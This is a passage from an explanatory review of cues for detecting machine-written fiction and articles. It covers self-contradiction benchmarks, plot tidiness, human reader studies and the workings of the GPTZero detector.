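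The novelists' score is probably lower than a careful reader's would be. They earned one dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, which is six minutes per story if they worked ten hours a day. The English students, who earned five dollars a story and had only one error to find in a much shorter text, caught 64%. Li and colleagues also counted all 1,000 planted errors as genuine. In the fairy-tale project, people rejected about 30% of the errors that a model had planted. If some of the 1,000 were equally unconvincing, the scores for both the novelists and the checker are too low.

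The contradictions that the checker flags also need review, since two of the five examples that Li and colleagues print look doubtful. In one, a narrator plays music beneath the ruins of "a forgotten opera house" and later recalls a night when the house was "alive with anticipation". The checker counted this as a contradiction, but the second passage reads like a memory from before the building was ruined. In the other, a narrator began hitchhiking "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says that he has been doing it for about six years. Both can be true if the scene takes place in the mid-1990s. The checker seems to have treated the first remark as meaning that he had been hitchhiking for ten years.

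Changing the checker or its instructions can greatly alter the count. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used ConStory-Bench's prompts and error types but revised the judging instructions and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a story of about 10,000 words in one go, the judge reported 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words, spanning 5.4 subtypes.

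The second figure is the one to compare with the original scores, because Wan and Chen report that ConStory-Bench's released code counts the subtypes of contradiction in a story, not individual contradictions, so three wrong dates would count once. Even so, 5.4 is almost 50 times GPT-5's score of 0.113. A later OpenAI model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the judging probably explains most of the gap.

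A small test by Wan and Chen shows how sensitive a judge can be to changes in its input. They told the judge to report only contradictions that came after a marker in the text. They ran it on 20 stories twice, first without the marker and then with it placed before chapter one, and checked every reported contradiction by hand. The second run produced nearly three times as many reports, and about the same proportion were correct. The first run found about 38% of the genuine errors that turned up in either run, and the second found about 91%.

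*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) used the same judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to check 200 ConStory-Bench stories that GPT-5 had written with a memory system, which is software that stores a story's facts and supplies them as the model writes. The result was 0.185 errors per 10,000 words, far below the 5.4 that Wan and Chen report for GPT-5.6 Luna. The writing methods also differed, but these figures are too far apart to establish a typical number of contradictions.

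### Newer models and longer stories

Tests of 2026 models suggest that simple prompting now produces very few detected errors, though these tests used milder judges. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 38 of the ConStory-Bench prompts to four models and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to count the errors.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words, single prompt | Range across four multi-stage writing systems |
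|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.520 | 10.5–13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.199 | 3.2–7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 2.7–6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.067 | 0.8–7.2 |

If all 38 of GPT-5.5's stories had been 10,000 words long, its score would mean two or three errors in the whole set. No human readers checked these counts, and the judge was also one of the models under test. But the same judge was used throughout, so the last column is still informative. Multi-stage systems divide the writing among several model calls, such as one that plans and others that write the scenes. All four systems produced more contradictions than a single prompt, whichever model they used. Ma and colleagues' own system did better than most of them, at 0.2 to 2.1, but was still less consistent than a single prompt.

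The likely reason is that a model writing a story in one go has all the earlier text in its context, while a call that writes one scene in a multi-stage system may have only a plan, some notes and the end of the previous scene. If the notes omit the colour of a coat, the next scene can easily give it a different one.

Notes can also cause errors when they record too little about what each character knows. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. If the memory stored only the key's latest location, the story would have Leo look in the book. The paper's own memory system, which scored 0.185, keeps each character's beliefs separate from the facts. With another memory system, AriGraph, GPT-5's stories had 1.125 errors per 10,000 words, so the same model's error rate can vary with the software around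 it.

Small tests can make models look different when they aren't. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had several models write 20 stories each at different lengths and used the official checker to find errors. At about 3,000 words, GPT-5.4-nano had no detected errors and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 0.17, which works out to one error in one story. At about 6,000 words, Qwen3.5-Plus's score rose to 0.41, but Grok-4-Fast's fell from 1.39 to 0.48. The averages imply that Grok's errors fell from nine to six. These counts are too small to confirm or refute the steady growth with length found in the larger study.

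Wan and Chen extended the test to stories of 100,000 words, the length of a novel. They first noticed that automatic judges miss contradictions in stories this long. A judge reading whole stories reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and only 9.3 at 100,000, so the rate per 10,000 words halved although the writing hadn't obviously improved. They then had the judge count only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still comparing those words with everything before them.

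The rate of contradictions could rise steeply in a novel, because each new fact can conflict with any earlier one. A sentence in a 10,000-word story has an average of 5,000 words before it, while a sentence in the last tenth of a 100,000-word novel has about 95,000. If every pair of facts were equally likely to conflict, contradictions would be about 19 times as frequent in that last tenth as in the story.

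The actual increase was far smaller. When the models wrote chapters from an outline and a running summary, the rate rose from 9.2 to 11.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 6.7 to 9.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. When they kept a structured record of characters, events and unresolved plot points, and could look up earlier chapters, it rose only from 6.4 to 7.2 with DeepSeek and from 6.8 to 7.2 with Luna. Most facts in a novel never come up again, which may be why the rate rises so little with length.

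### Contradiction as a cue

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a reader would identify a machine-written story this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories averaged 0.37 detected errors each. If 88% of those were real and the checker found 55% of all errors, the true average was about 0.6. A reader who noticed 17% of them, as the web novelists did, would notice about 0.1 per story, and so would find an error in at most one story in ten. At the English students' rate of 64%, the reader would find one in at most four stories in ten. A reader who found no errors could not conclude anything from that.

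If the stricter judge's count is correct and a 10,000-word story contains eight real contradictions, a reader who notices only 17% of them would still find one or two. Readers might then often see contradictions in machine fiction. Contradictions would help identify it only if human stories had clearly fewer by the same count, and ConStory-Bench has no human-written baseline. Running its checker on a few hundred published stories of similar length would provide one, and would also show how often the checker flags contradictions in edited fiction.

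Some of the contradictions the checker found in human fiction would be deliberate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker labels every passage as either consistent or contradictory, and can't recognise a surprise ending or information that the author has held back on purpose. Human fiction with unreliable narrators might therefore score worse than a plain machine-generated story with no intentional deception.

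The benchmark also covers only English fiction that follows Western conventions. Li and colleagues did not test whether their categories suit other storytelling traditions, so their error rates may not hold for novels in Chinese or Arabic. Even the checks for names would need care, since a character in a Russian novel may go by a first name and patronymic in one scene and a nickname in the next.

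Human authors also make plain mistakes. In Conan Doyle's first Sherlock Holmes novel, *A Study in Scarlet*, Dr Watson has a war wound in his left arm. In the second, *The Sign of Four*, published a few years later, the wound is in his leg. Lewis used the case to ask what can be true in a story that contradicts itself. Ahuja and colleagues class it as a harmless plot hole, because nothing important in the plot depends on where Watson was wounded. A change of eye colour in a machine's story is the same kind of mistake.

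## Plot structure as a marker: are machine stories too tidy?

Plot structure is separate from contradictions in a story's facts. It covers how events cause one another, how many storylines there are, the order in which the narrator tells them and how they end. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared 61,608 human and machine stories and concluded that machine plots are tidier. In the machine stories, events follow more directly from one another, subplots are rarer, and narrators more often state the theme explicitly.

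### From 10,272 stories to 304 questions

The human texts were 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a large collection of digitised books. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each story and wrote a prompt of up to 120 words that could have led to it. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) then wrote stories from that prompt, refusing 24 times in total. The stories average 4,753 words.

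The researchers had GPT-5.1 propose the features. It first outlined the characters, causes, setting, order of events and other elements of each story in a sample of 600, six for each of 100 prompts. It then compared the outlines for each prompt, with authorship hidden, and proposed questions that might separate them. Every question needed a fixed set of answers. One question was how continuous the chain of causes is from the first incident to the ending, on a scale of 1 to 5. Three rounds produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304.

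The outlines steered GPT-5.1 away from questions about style. In an early trial without them, it generated more questions about humour, vocabulary and imagery, and only 6 of the 20 most useful features were the same as with the outlines.

Gemini 3 Flash read each story in full and answered the 304 questions about it. Russell and colleagues then trained a classifier on the answers and tested it on stories from 1,377 other prompts.

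### How well the classifiers did

The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for human and machine stories. A program that labeled every story machine-written would score about 45%.

| What the classifier used | Features | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative features | 257 | 93.2% |
| Style features | 39 | 85.8% |
| All features | 304 | 96.0% |
| Core narrative features | 30 | 84.8% |
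| Raw text (three trained classifiers) | varies | 99.7–99.9% |

The narrative set excludes the 39 style features and eight others that depend heavily on style. Sentence rhythm is one of the style features, and sentence-length statistics are among the 144 surface measurements used by one of the raw-text classifiers, which scored 99.8%. The paper gives no separate result for sentence rhythm or sentence length.

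Classifiers that used the wording of the stories therefore did best. Narrative features may still be useful because they may remain detectable after editing. To test this, Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple prose and other stock faults in 278 of its own stories. The narrative classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. But the edits didn't change the plots, so a large drop would have been surprising. The test also covered only one model's stories.

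The published scores also imply that the narrative classifier caught about 98% of the machine stories but wrongly flagged about 11% of the human ones. If a magazine received 1,000 submissions and models had written 100 of them, the classifier would flag about 98 machine stories and 102 human ones.

Tidy plotting also accounts for only part of the 93.2%. Classifiers trained on one group of features at a time scored 80.2% with characters, 74.5% with plot, 67.8% with events and 62.0% with the handling of time. Dropping any one group from the full narrative set lowered the score by at most 1.2 points. The widest gap among the core features was in emotion: machine stories conveyed it mainly through bodily sensations 81% of the time, compared with 38% for human stories. The researchers class this as a narrative choice, but many editors would call it style.

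### How much tidier the machine plots were

These are the core features that bear most directly on tidiness. The machine figures are averages over the five models.

| Feature | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding | 27% | 47% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Explicitness of theme (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
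| Continuity of the causal chain (1–5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Jumps in time (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Use of flashbacks and flash-forwards (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.31 |

Each of these differences is a weak clue by itself. More than half of the human stories had no subplots either, so in an equal mix of human and machine stories, a story without subplots has a 58% chance of being machine-written. The gap in causal continuity is about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The classifier does well because it combines hundreds of such clues.

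Russell and colleagues also describe human stories as having more loose ends. That may be right, but none of the core features counts loose ends. The full set includes a question about how completely the story closes, but that question isn't among the core features, which had to separate human from machine stories consistently across all five models.

The models differ in how they plot. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings, Claude's events escalated the least, and GPT more often left reconciliations partial or ambiguous. Models also write some unusual plots. Russell and colleagues measured a story's rarity by how far its features lay from those of its nearest neighbours. Human stories were rarer on average, but the rarest 1% of the test stories were 42 human and 41 machine stories, from a set with five machine stories for every human one.

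### A tidy plan with faulty details

None of the features the paper lists measures contradiction. The closest is the continuity of the causal chain, but a story can score well on that and still get its facts wrong.

A tidy plot can still contain contradictions. Suppose Marta sells her father's boat to a neighbour, who finds a letter under its seat. The letter leads Marta to a half-brother, they scatter their father's ashes together, and the narrator remarks that forgiveness takes time. The plot is tidy because each event causes the next, there is no subplot, and the theme is obvious. If the letter is dated 1987 when the neighbour finds it and 1992 when Marta reads it, the story contradicts itself, but each event still causes the next. A version that opens at the funeral, jumps back thirty years and never explains why the neighbour wanted the boat is much less tidy, but it may contain no contradiction.

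A model can write a tidy plot and still contradict itself, because a plot outline involves only a few decisions and resembles many outlines seen in training, while a long story has hundreds of details to keep consistent. Tidiness may even prevent mistakes, since a single storyline told in order leaves fewer dates and whereabouts to reconcile. If so, asking a model for more subplots and flashbacks to make its story look more human could produce more contradictions. This is a guess, but ConStory-Bench's checker could test it.

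ConStory-Bench counts an abandoned plot element as an error, but Russell and colleagues associate loose ends with human authors, so the same loose end could make a story look both more flawed and more likely to be human-written.

Some evidence from Chinese fiction fits the idea that machine stories have neat outlines but poor execution. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), models including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B reproduced rigid plot templates when they continued a story, but the logical links between plot steps were often weak. That weakness is hard to reconcile with the tighter causal chains in the English stories. The models, methods and language all differed, so it isn't clear which explains the conflict.

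### Can a model read a plot reliably?

All the figures on tidiness depend on Gemini 3 Flash's answers. Russell and colleagues had two people answer 240 of the same questions about 12 stories. One person's answers matched Gemini's 92% of the time and the other's 80%, while the two people's answers matched each other 77% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but 12 stories is a very small sample, and agreement could still be poor on particular questions despite these averages.

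In a later audit, *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) answered 14 of the questions again for 200 of the machine stories and found much lower agreement on some questions.

| Question | Exact agreement with Gemini |
|---|---|
| First, second or third person | 85.5% |
| Single clear climax | 79.5% |
| Jumps in time | 62.0% |
| Degree of closure | 34.5% |
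| Explicitness of causal links | 29.0% |

Agreement was lowest on the questions that need the most interpretation. Exact agreement is a strict test, because a 3 and a 4 on the same scale count as a mismatch. The new answers aren't a gold standard either, since one person produced them by reviewing an AI tool's preliminary labels. Sedaghat Payam recoded no human stories, so the audit can't show whether recoding would shrink the gap between human and machine plots.

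A consistent bias is more worrying than random misreadings, which would usually blur a real gap rather than create a false one. Gemini was given the full prose, so it may have rated a story's plot as tighter because the writing was smooth or explicit. It was also one of the five models that wrote the machine stories.

In *CraftAlign*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give some reason to take this seriously. They trained a smaller model to reproduce Gemini's 304 answers from only the first and last 512 tokens of each story. Classifiers using these predicted answers, style features included, separated human from machine stories almost as well as classifiers using the originals. The smaller model was not given the middle of a 5,000-word story, so it can't have tracked the plot, and much of the signal must come from the opening, the ending and the prose.

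They also turned the features into advice for rewriting machine stories, and their classifier labelled nearly half of the rewritten versions as human. The instructions did not allow changes to the main plot, the order of scenes or the ending. At least some narrative features therefore seem to change without major structural rewriting, though Russell and colleagues argue that such features are durable because changing them requires it.

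### What the prompts may have done

The human authors never saw the prompts, which a model wrote later by summarising each finished story in a single paragraph. The model's instructions called for the story's essence, theme or style, along with a situation and a conflict or question to explore. Such a paragraph states the theme and has little room for subplots. One prompt, based on a crime story, ends with an instruction that the events should leave the heroine's perspective forever altered. A model that follows this prompt will produce an explicit theme and a resolution through inner change, two of the traits that then count as machine habits.

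Length may also matter, because shorter stories have less room for subplots and flashbacks. Human stories averaged about 6,400 words, while those by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged around 3,000, often well short of what the prompt requested. Russell and colleagues found that their classifier did equally well on human and machine stories of similar length, but the 79% and 57% figures for stories without subplots are not adjusted for length. A fairer test would give human authors and models the same prompts and word limits.

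Shared prompts also make the models look more alike. Sedaghat Payam compared the average distance between two models' stories for the same prompt, D_same, with the average distance when the prompts were different but similar, D_matched:

(D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

The result was 0.41, meaning that stories from the same prompt were 41% closer. The figure fell to 0.25 when the comparison used only prompts with a very similar counterpart. Only 690 of the 10,248 prompts had one, and they may be unusual, but the drop suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. It also seems to depend heavily on how the stories are read. On a sample of 40 prompts, replacing Gemini's answers with the recoded ones halved the figure from 0.38 to 0.19.

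*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended requests. That claim came from comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any group of writers would look uniform by that standard. The paper concludes only that the published evidence doesn't show models to be uniform, not that they are diverse.

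The human stories are also a narrow sample. Those in Books3 were all published, usually after an editor had chosen and worked on them, while the machine stories were unedited drafts. An amateur's first draft might also have one storyline and a stated moral.

### Other evidence that machine plots are alike

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used amateur stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a given prompt, so the prompts did not have to be inferred afterwards. Ten models wrote from the same 44 prompts. Annotators read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the choice was between a person's story and another model's, they picked the other model's 91% of the time.

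When the first story was human, they picked the machine story over a second human one 73% of the time. This result comes from only 11 sets of stories, but an automatic measure gave a similar figure, 69%, on a far larger number. D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models write a kind of average story, close to many human ones but without their variety. If so, a generic plot is poor evidence that any one story is machine-written, because many human stories are also close to that average. The stories were only 200 to 300 words long, so the study is better evidence that machine plots are uniform than that they are tidy.

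Like sameness of style, uniformity of plot is visible only across many stories. For *Echoes in AI* (2025), GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. In 50 of them the policeman told him to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Most followed one plot, in which the main character settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition.

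According to IT之家's *AI 小说洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used an automated system to analyse thousands of machine stories and found monotonous characters and mostly happy endings that left little open.

It is less clear how easily a user can change these habits. D K and Hatzel found that raising the temperature, or telling a model what to avoid, did little to make its stories more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more diverse, but they were re-examining work on open-ended requests in general, such as asking for a metaphor about time.

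Many people who write fiction with a chatbot supply much of the plot themselves, a case Russell and colleagues did not test. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes a user who repeatedly requested versions of a time-travel story, giving the characters' names, their backstories, the forced marriage they had to prevent and even the purchase of a scarf at a market. GPT-3.5 worked nearly every detail into a 679-word story, so any tidiness in the plot may have come from the user.

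## What human readers notice

Readers may sense that a text's sentences are all alike or that a story's details don't fit together, even though few count the words in each sentence or check every fact against the others. To find out what readers notice, researchers ask them to guess who wrote a text and explain why. These explanations can be wrong, because people don't always know what guided their guesses.

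### Readers of early models

In *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) tested detection with a game. Players read a news article one sentence at a time and stopped when they thought the text had become machine-written. The article began with sentences from the New York Times and switched at some point to text from a model called GROVER. Among paid players who passed an attention check, 15.8% of guesses identified the exact sentence where the switch occurred, and the average guess came two sentences too late.

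Many players gave similar reasons: a sentence didn't follow from the ones before it, the punctuation was odd, or the text repeated itself. The first reason could include contradictions, but the printed examples are mostly irrelevant remarks, such as a mention of tarot cards in an obituary. One player found a sentence "too short and simple" to be human, although popular advice treats an occasional short sentence as a human touch. Dugan and colleagues didn't count how often each reason came up.

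Readers did no better than chance at telling text by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from human text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 people five short passages each from stories, news articles and recipes. People who saw a mixture of human and GPT-3 text were right 49.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for those who saw human text mixed with text from the older GPT-2.

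The researchers sorted 150 of the GPT-3 group's explanations by topic. About 47% of the labels concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. Readers disagreed about whether a spelling mistake or a formal tone pointed to a person or a machine. Most passages were only a little over 100 words long, which left little room for a contradiction or a pattern of sentence lengths to emerge.

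### Readers who can tell the difference

Some readers in a later study did far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested people on 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half came from eight American publications. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro (an OpenAI reasoning model) wrote the other half from the same headlines. For two of the batches, the researchers tried to disguise the machine text.

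Four people who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the machine articles in the first batch, but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. Over all five batches, the majority vote of these five was correct for 299 of the 300 articles.

The researchers selected these readers for accuracy as well as frequent use, although the paper's title suggests that frequent use makes a good detector. After one frequent user did well in a pilot, they recruited ten more people with similar experience and gave them five difficult articles. Five people got at least four right, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the first batch. The other six recruits failed, so the study is good evidence that some experienced users are excellent detectors, but not that most are. Even among the selected readers,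 one caught only 17% of the undisguised o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones.

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the work on entropy peaks, also found high accuracy. The study tested 19 people who research or work with language models, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Kazakh, Russian and Vietnamese. Their average accuracy was 87.6%.

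Most of the tests were easier than the task a teacher or editor faces, because readers saw a human text beside a machine text and had to pick the human one. When they judged single texts, they scored 50% on Arabic tweets and 80% on Russian summaries of academic papers. With pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia introductions, they scored only 51%. Most tests had only one reader. The Japanese result is uncertain because the paper gives it as 86.4% in one place and 62% in another.

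Formatting also revealed the source of some texts. In the Italian test, the models put headlines between double asterisks, and the reader was confident after two or three examples. In one Arabic test, human articles appeared as a single block of text while GPT-4o's had paragraph breaks. Wang and colleagues suggest that such blocks may come from the way the human texts were collected and converted, in which case the reader was partly detecting how the data had been prepared.

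### Sentence rhythm as a reason

The five expert readers of English articles wrote 1,500 explanations. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort them into categories, and one explanation could fall into several. These are the six most common categories and the one closest to contradiction.

| Reason | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% |
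| Originality | 23.7% |
| Quotations | 22.3% |
| Clarity | 19.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 7.2% |

Sentence structure came second, but the category covers much more than length. It includes stock patterns such as "not only ... but also" and the habit of listing exactly three things. One reader praised "short choppy sentences and paragraphs" as human, while another complained of repeated contrasts and groups of three. Therefore, at most 35.9% of explanations mentioned variation in sentence length, and the share could be far lower.

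Sentence structure sometimes misled these readers. The majority missed only one machine article, a piece by o1-pro about a possible undiscovered planet. In it, the three readers who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues of either kind. Russell and colleagues also warn that fixating on sentence structure can lead experts to flag human articles as machine-written.

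The multilingual study lists five general differences between human and model texts, drawn from its readers' notes. One is that human texts vary more in length, structure, style and sentiment. "Length" here mostly means the length of a whole text. For example, the readers judged by eye that some human answers on the Chinese question site Zhihu were extremely short and others very long, and that human summaries of English peer reviews varied more in length than the models' did.

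The comparison also shares the pooling problem of the newspaper and speech studies, because in each test many people wrote the human texts but only one or a few models wrote the machine texts. Readers often saw hundreds of pairs, so they could learn a model's habits, which someone judging a single essay can't do.

A few of the notes concern sentences. Vietnamese journalists wrote long sentences in their news summaries, while GPT-4o usually wrote short ones. The reader of Chinese government reports found that the machine versions varied little in rhythm. In Kazakh, many machine sentences ended with the same formula, "bolyp tabylady" (roughly "is"), which is a repetition of wording and structure rather than length.

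Other cues worked only in particular languages, so advice written for English readers would miss them. Japanese news normally uses a plain style, but the models often wrote in the polite style, which changes the verb endings. Hindi journalists used idioms and words from Urdu that were missing from the machine articles. One model mixed Arabic dialects within a tweet. The passive voice is more common in Italian than in English, but the models rarely used it, even after the researchers improved their prompts.

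### Contradiction as a reason

Readers rarely named contradiction in either study. Russell and colleagues have no category for texts that contradict themselves. The closest is factual accuracy, at 7.2%, and the printed example is a mistake about the real world, in which an article called a backflip a "quad axel" (a figure-skating jump with four and a half turns). Self-contradiction is not among the five general differences in the multilingual study. One Arabic reader took an obvious error, confusing MERS with Covid, as a sign of a human author because a machine seemed unlikely to make it.

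Most of these texts were short and factual, so readers had few chances to find contradictions in a plot. Contradictions are easy to miss even in fiction. Two novelists who searched machine stories for planted errors found fewer than one in five of them, and a reader who is only wondering who wrote the story would probably find fewer still. Russell and colleagues used 30 stories from Reddit and 30 by a model in a pilot test, but the readers mostly noticed superficial differences, such as "u" for "you" and words in capitals.

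The best evidence about inconsistency comes from stories that Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) call Frankentexts. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, they gave models a story prompt and 1,500 random paragraphs from published books. The models had to write about 500 words, copying 90% of them word for word from the paragraphs and adding only what was needed to join the pieces. The models then edited the draft up to three times to remove contradictions and other faults.

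Three readers judged 30 of these stories and, on average, labelled 56% as probably AI-written. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 33% of the same stories as machine-written or mixed, and two other detectors flagged none. The readers complained of missing logic, scenes that seemed to come from elsewhere, and sudden changes of tense or viewpoint. According to Pham and colleagues, the readers often based their judgements about authorship on such surface faults, including abrupt changes of tone and awkward punctuation.

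The three readers saw no stories written entirely by people, so nobody knows how many of those they would have flagged. A reader who called everything machine-written would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show that people beat the detector by noticing inconsistencies. The readers also disagreed about which stories to flag. The published agreement figures imply that they were unanimous on seven of the 30 stories. Three people guessing at random, with the same overall share of yes and no answers, would have been unanimous on eight or nine.

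The experiment is more useful for separating inconsistency from machine wording. The table compares ordinary stories with stitched ones, with 100 stories per row. GPT-4.1 judged whether each story was coherent.

| Story | Share of text copied from books | Coherent, according to GPT-4.1 | Human, according to Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary | – | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stitched | 75% | 81% | 59% |
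| GPT-5, ordinary | – | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5, stitched | 82% | 42% | 79% |

The stories that contained the most human prose were the least coherent. When the researchers asked Gemini to copy less, coherence rose and Pangram flagged more of the stories. A reader who took inconsistency as a sign of machine wording would therefore rank these stories in roughly the wrong order. (GPT-4.1 is a rough judge. It agreed with the majority of the readers about coherence on 70% of the stories they had both assessed.)

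Inconsistency here is a sign that the text was assembled. Its paragraphs come from authors who knew nothing of one another's characters, and the faults appear where the paragraphs meet. A person who pasted together paragraphs from a dozen novels would have the same problem, as do multi-stage writing systems that build a story scene by scene. A reader who suspects a machine because a story switches from "she" to "I" may be right about how someone put the text together but wrong about who wrote the sentences.

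### Reasons given and cues used

A reader might recognise a machine-written article by a word such as "delve" but, when asked for reasons, also say that the sentences seemed uniform, even though rhythm had no effect on the guess. To test whether rhythm affects guesses, researchers could split and join sentences in machine-written articles until their lengths vary as much as a journalist's, changing as few words as possible, and see whether readers' guesses change. To test the effect of contradictions, they could add one to half the copies of some human and machine stories and ask readers who wrote each copy.

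None of these six studies did either. The projects that planted errors in stories asked people to find the errors, not to guess the author. Several of the studies did change something related, though, and their results suggest caution about accepting the reasons readers give.

Clark and colleagues tried to change what readers looked for. They told one new group that repetition and factual errors could be useful clues and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. This group was right 52% of the time, which wasn't a significant improvement on 50%. Another group practised on three texts and read an explanation of each answer. Afterwards, half the labels on this group's comments concerned content, double the earlier share, but accuracy rose only to 55%.

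The expert readers' reasons were more informative. Russell and colleagues paid the five experts to list their clues, combined the lists into a guide, and gave it to GPT-4o. When GPT-4o had to explain its decisions, it caught 78% of machine articles with the guide and 42% without it, but it also wrongly flagged more human articles (11%, up from 2%). It caught only 3% of the o1-pro articles written to avoid detection, while a majority vote of the experts caught them all. The guide didn't help a second model, o1. Either the experts noticed things they hadn't written down, or the models applied the guide badly.

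The researchers had disguised those o1-pro articles by telling the model to avoid everything in the same guide, including typical machine sentence structures. The majority still identified all 30, which suggests that readers didn't need the most obvious sentence patterns. But the instructions also covered vocabulary, tone, introductions and endings, and the paper doesn't report whether sentence lengths became more varied.

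The multilingual study has the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues rewrote their prompts to ask for more concrete detail, less formatting and more varied length and structure, and readers' average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. The new Hindi prompt also gave the model the original article, and in English the machine-written review summaries stayed uniform in length and structure. The drop shows that prompts can make machine text harder to recognise, but because several things changed at once, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from variety.

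Only one of the six studies measured the spread of sentence lengths in the texts its readers judged. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with the help of a Claude chatbot. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detector would analyse their work, and the other nine didn't. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one "written by a human". Every writer had a chatbot, though the judges didn't know this, so the experiment tests the effect of the warning, not whether people can tell human writing from machine writing.

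Judges chose the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. The two groups overlapped heavily in the standard deviation of sentence length, vocabulary variety and the use of contractions. Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something these measures miss. They may have, but 41 pieces are too few to rule out a modest difference in sentence length. Most judges also read only a 150-word preview, or about seven or eight sentences of ordinary length.

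Much of the judges' preference for warned writers came from two pieces by one person, who wrote both without using the chatbot. Judges chose these pieces in 133 of 178 comparisons (75%). Without them, the share of comparisons won by warned writers falls from 54.1% to 52.1%. If the judges had been guessing, a result at least this far from 50% would have occurred about 7 or 8% of the time, which is too often to meet the usual standard of significance. Even that calculation assumes the comparisons were independent, although the same few pieces appeared repeatedly.

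That writer's pieces come closest to a direct test of human against chatbot-assisted prose. Tabach says they have frequent contractions, personal phrasing and sentences of varied length. Any of these features could have persuaded the judges, but with only one such writer we can't tell which did.

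## Detectors, false accusations and disputed books

Schools, publishers and prize juries use detectors to make decisions about real writers, so a wrong result can harm someone, unlike a wrong guess in a reader study. Much of what these institutions have heard about burstiness originated with GPTZero.

### What GPTZero measured

GPTZero had seven million views and half a million users in its first week, according to Tian. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) gives an unusually exact description of how it worked. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2 calculated the perplexity of each sentence, and the burstiness score was the standard deviation of those perplexities. Low perplexity or low burstiness counted as evidence that a model had written the text. (The paper has "high perplexity" at this point, which is the reverse of GPTZero's own explanation.)

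In the example from the first section, one passage had sentence perplexities of 8, 8 and 8, and the other had 2, 32 and 8. Their burstiness scores would be 0 and about 13. If the words of the second passage's middle sentence became two bits more surprising on average, that sentence's perplexity would rise from 32 to 128, and the passage's burstiness from about 13 to 58. One odd sentence, such as a list of foreign names, could therefore make a short text look much more human.

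Tian justified the burstiness score by arguing that people's short-term memory discourages them from writing similar things twice, while a model uses the same rule to choose every word. But using the same rule doesn't make every word equally predictable. GPTZero also published a rough guide for perplexity, in which a score above 85 meant the author was more likely than not to be human. It set no threshold for burstiness, so a teacher couldn't tell how low a score had to be to suggest that a model wrote the text.

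In autumn 2023, GPTZero replaced its perplexity and burstiness scores with deep learning, in which a neural network learns its own cues from examples. Older descriptions remain in circulation. Tian's article now opens with a notice of the change, but its main text still lists the two scores as one of the detector's seven "indicators". GPTZero's home page lists perplexity and burstiness among the factors that AI detectors most commonly look for, and defines burstiness as variation in sentence length and style. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (March 2025) still described GPTZero as using both scores.

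### What replaced it

*GPTZero*, the company's technical report (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes a neural network trained on about 28.5 million documents. More than half are news articles and less than 1% are essays. The report lists no separate category for fiction. The network classifies each text as human, AI or mixed, and also scores every sentence.

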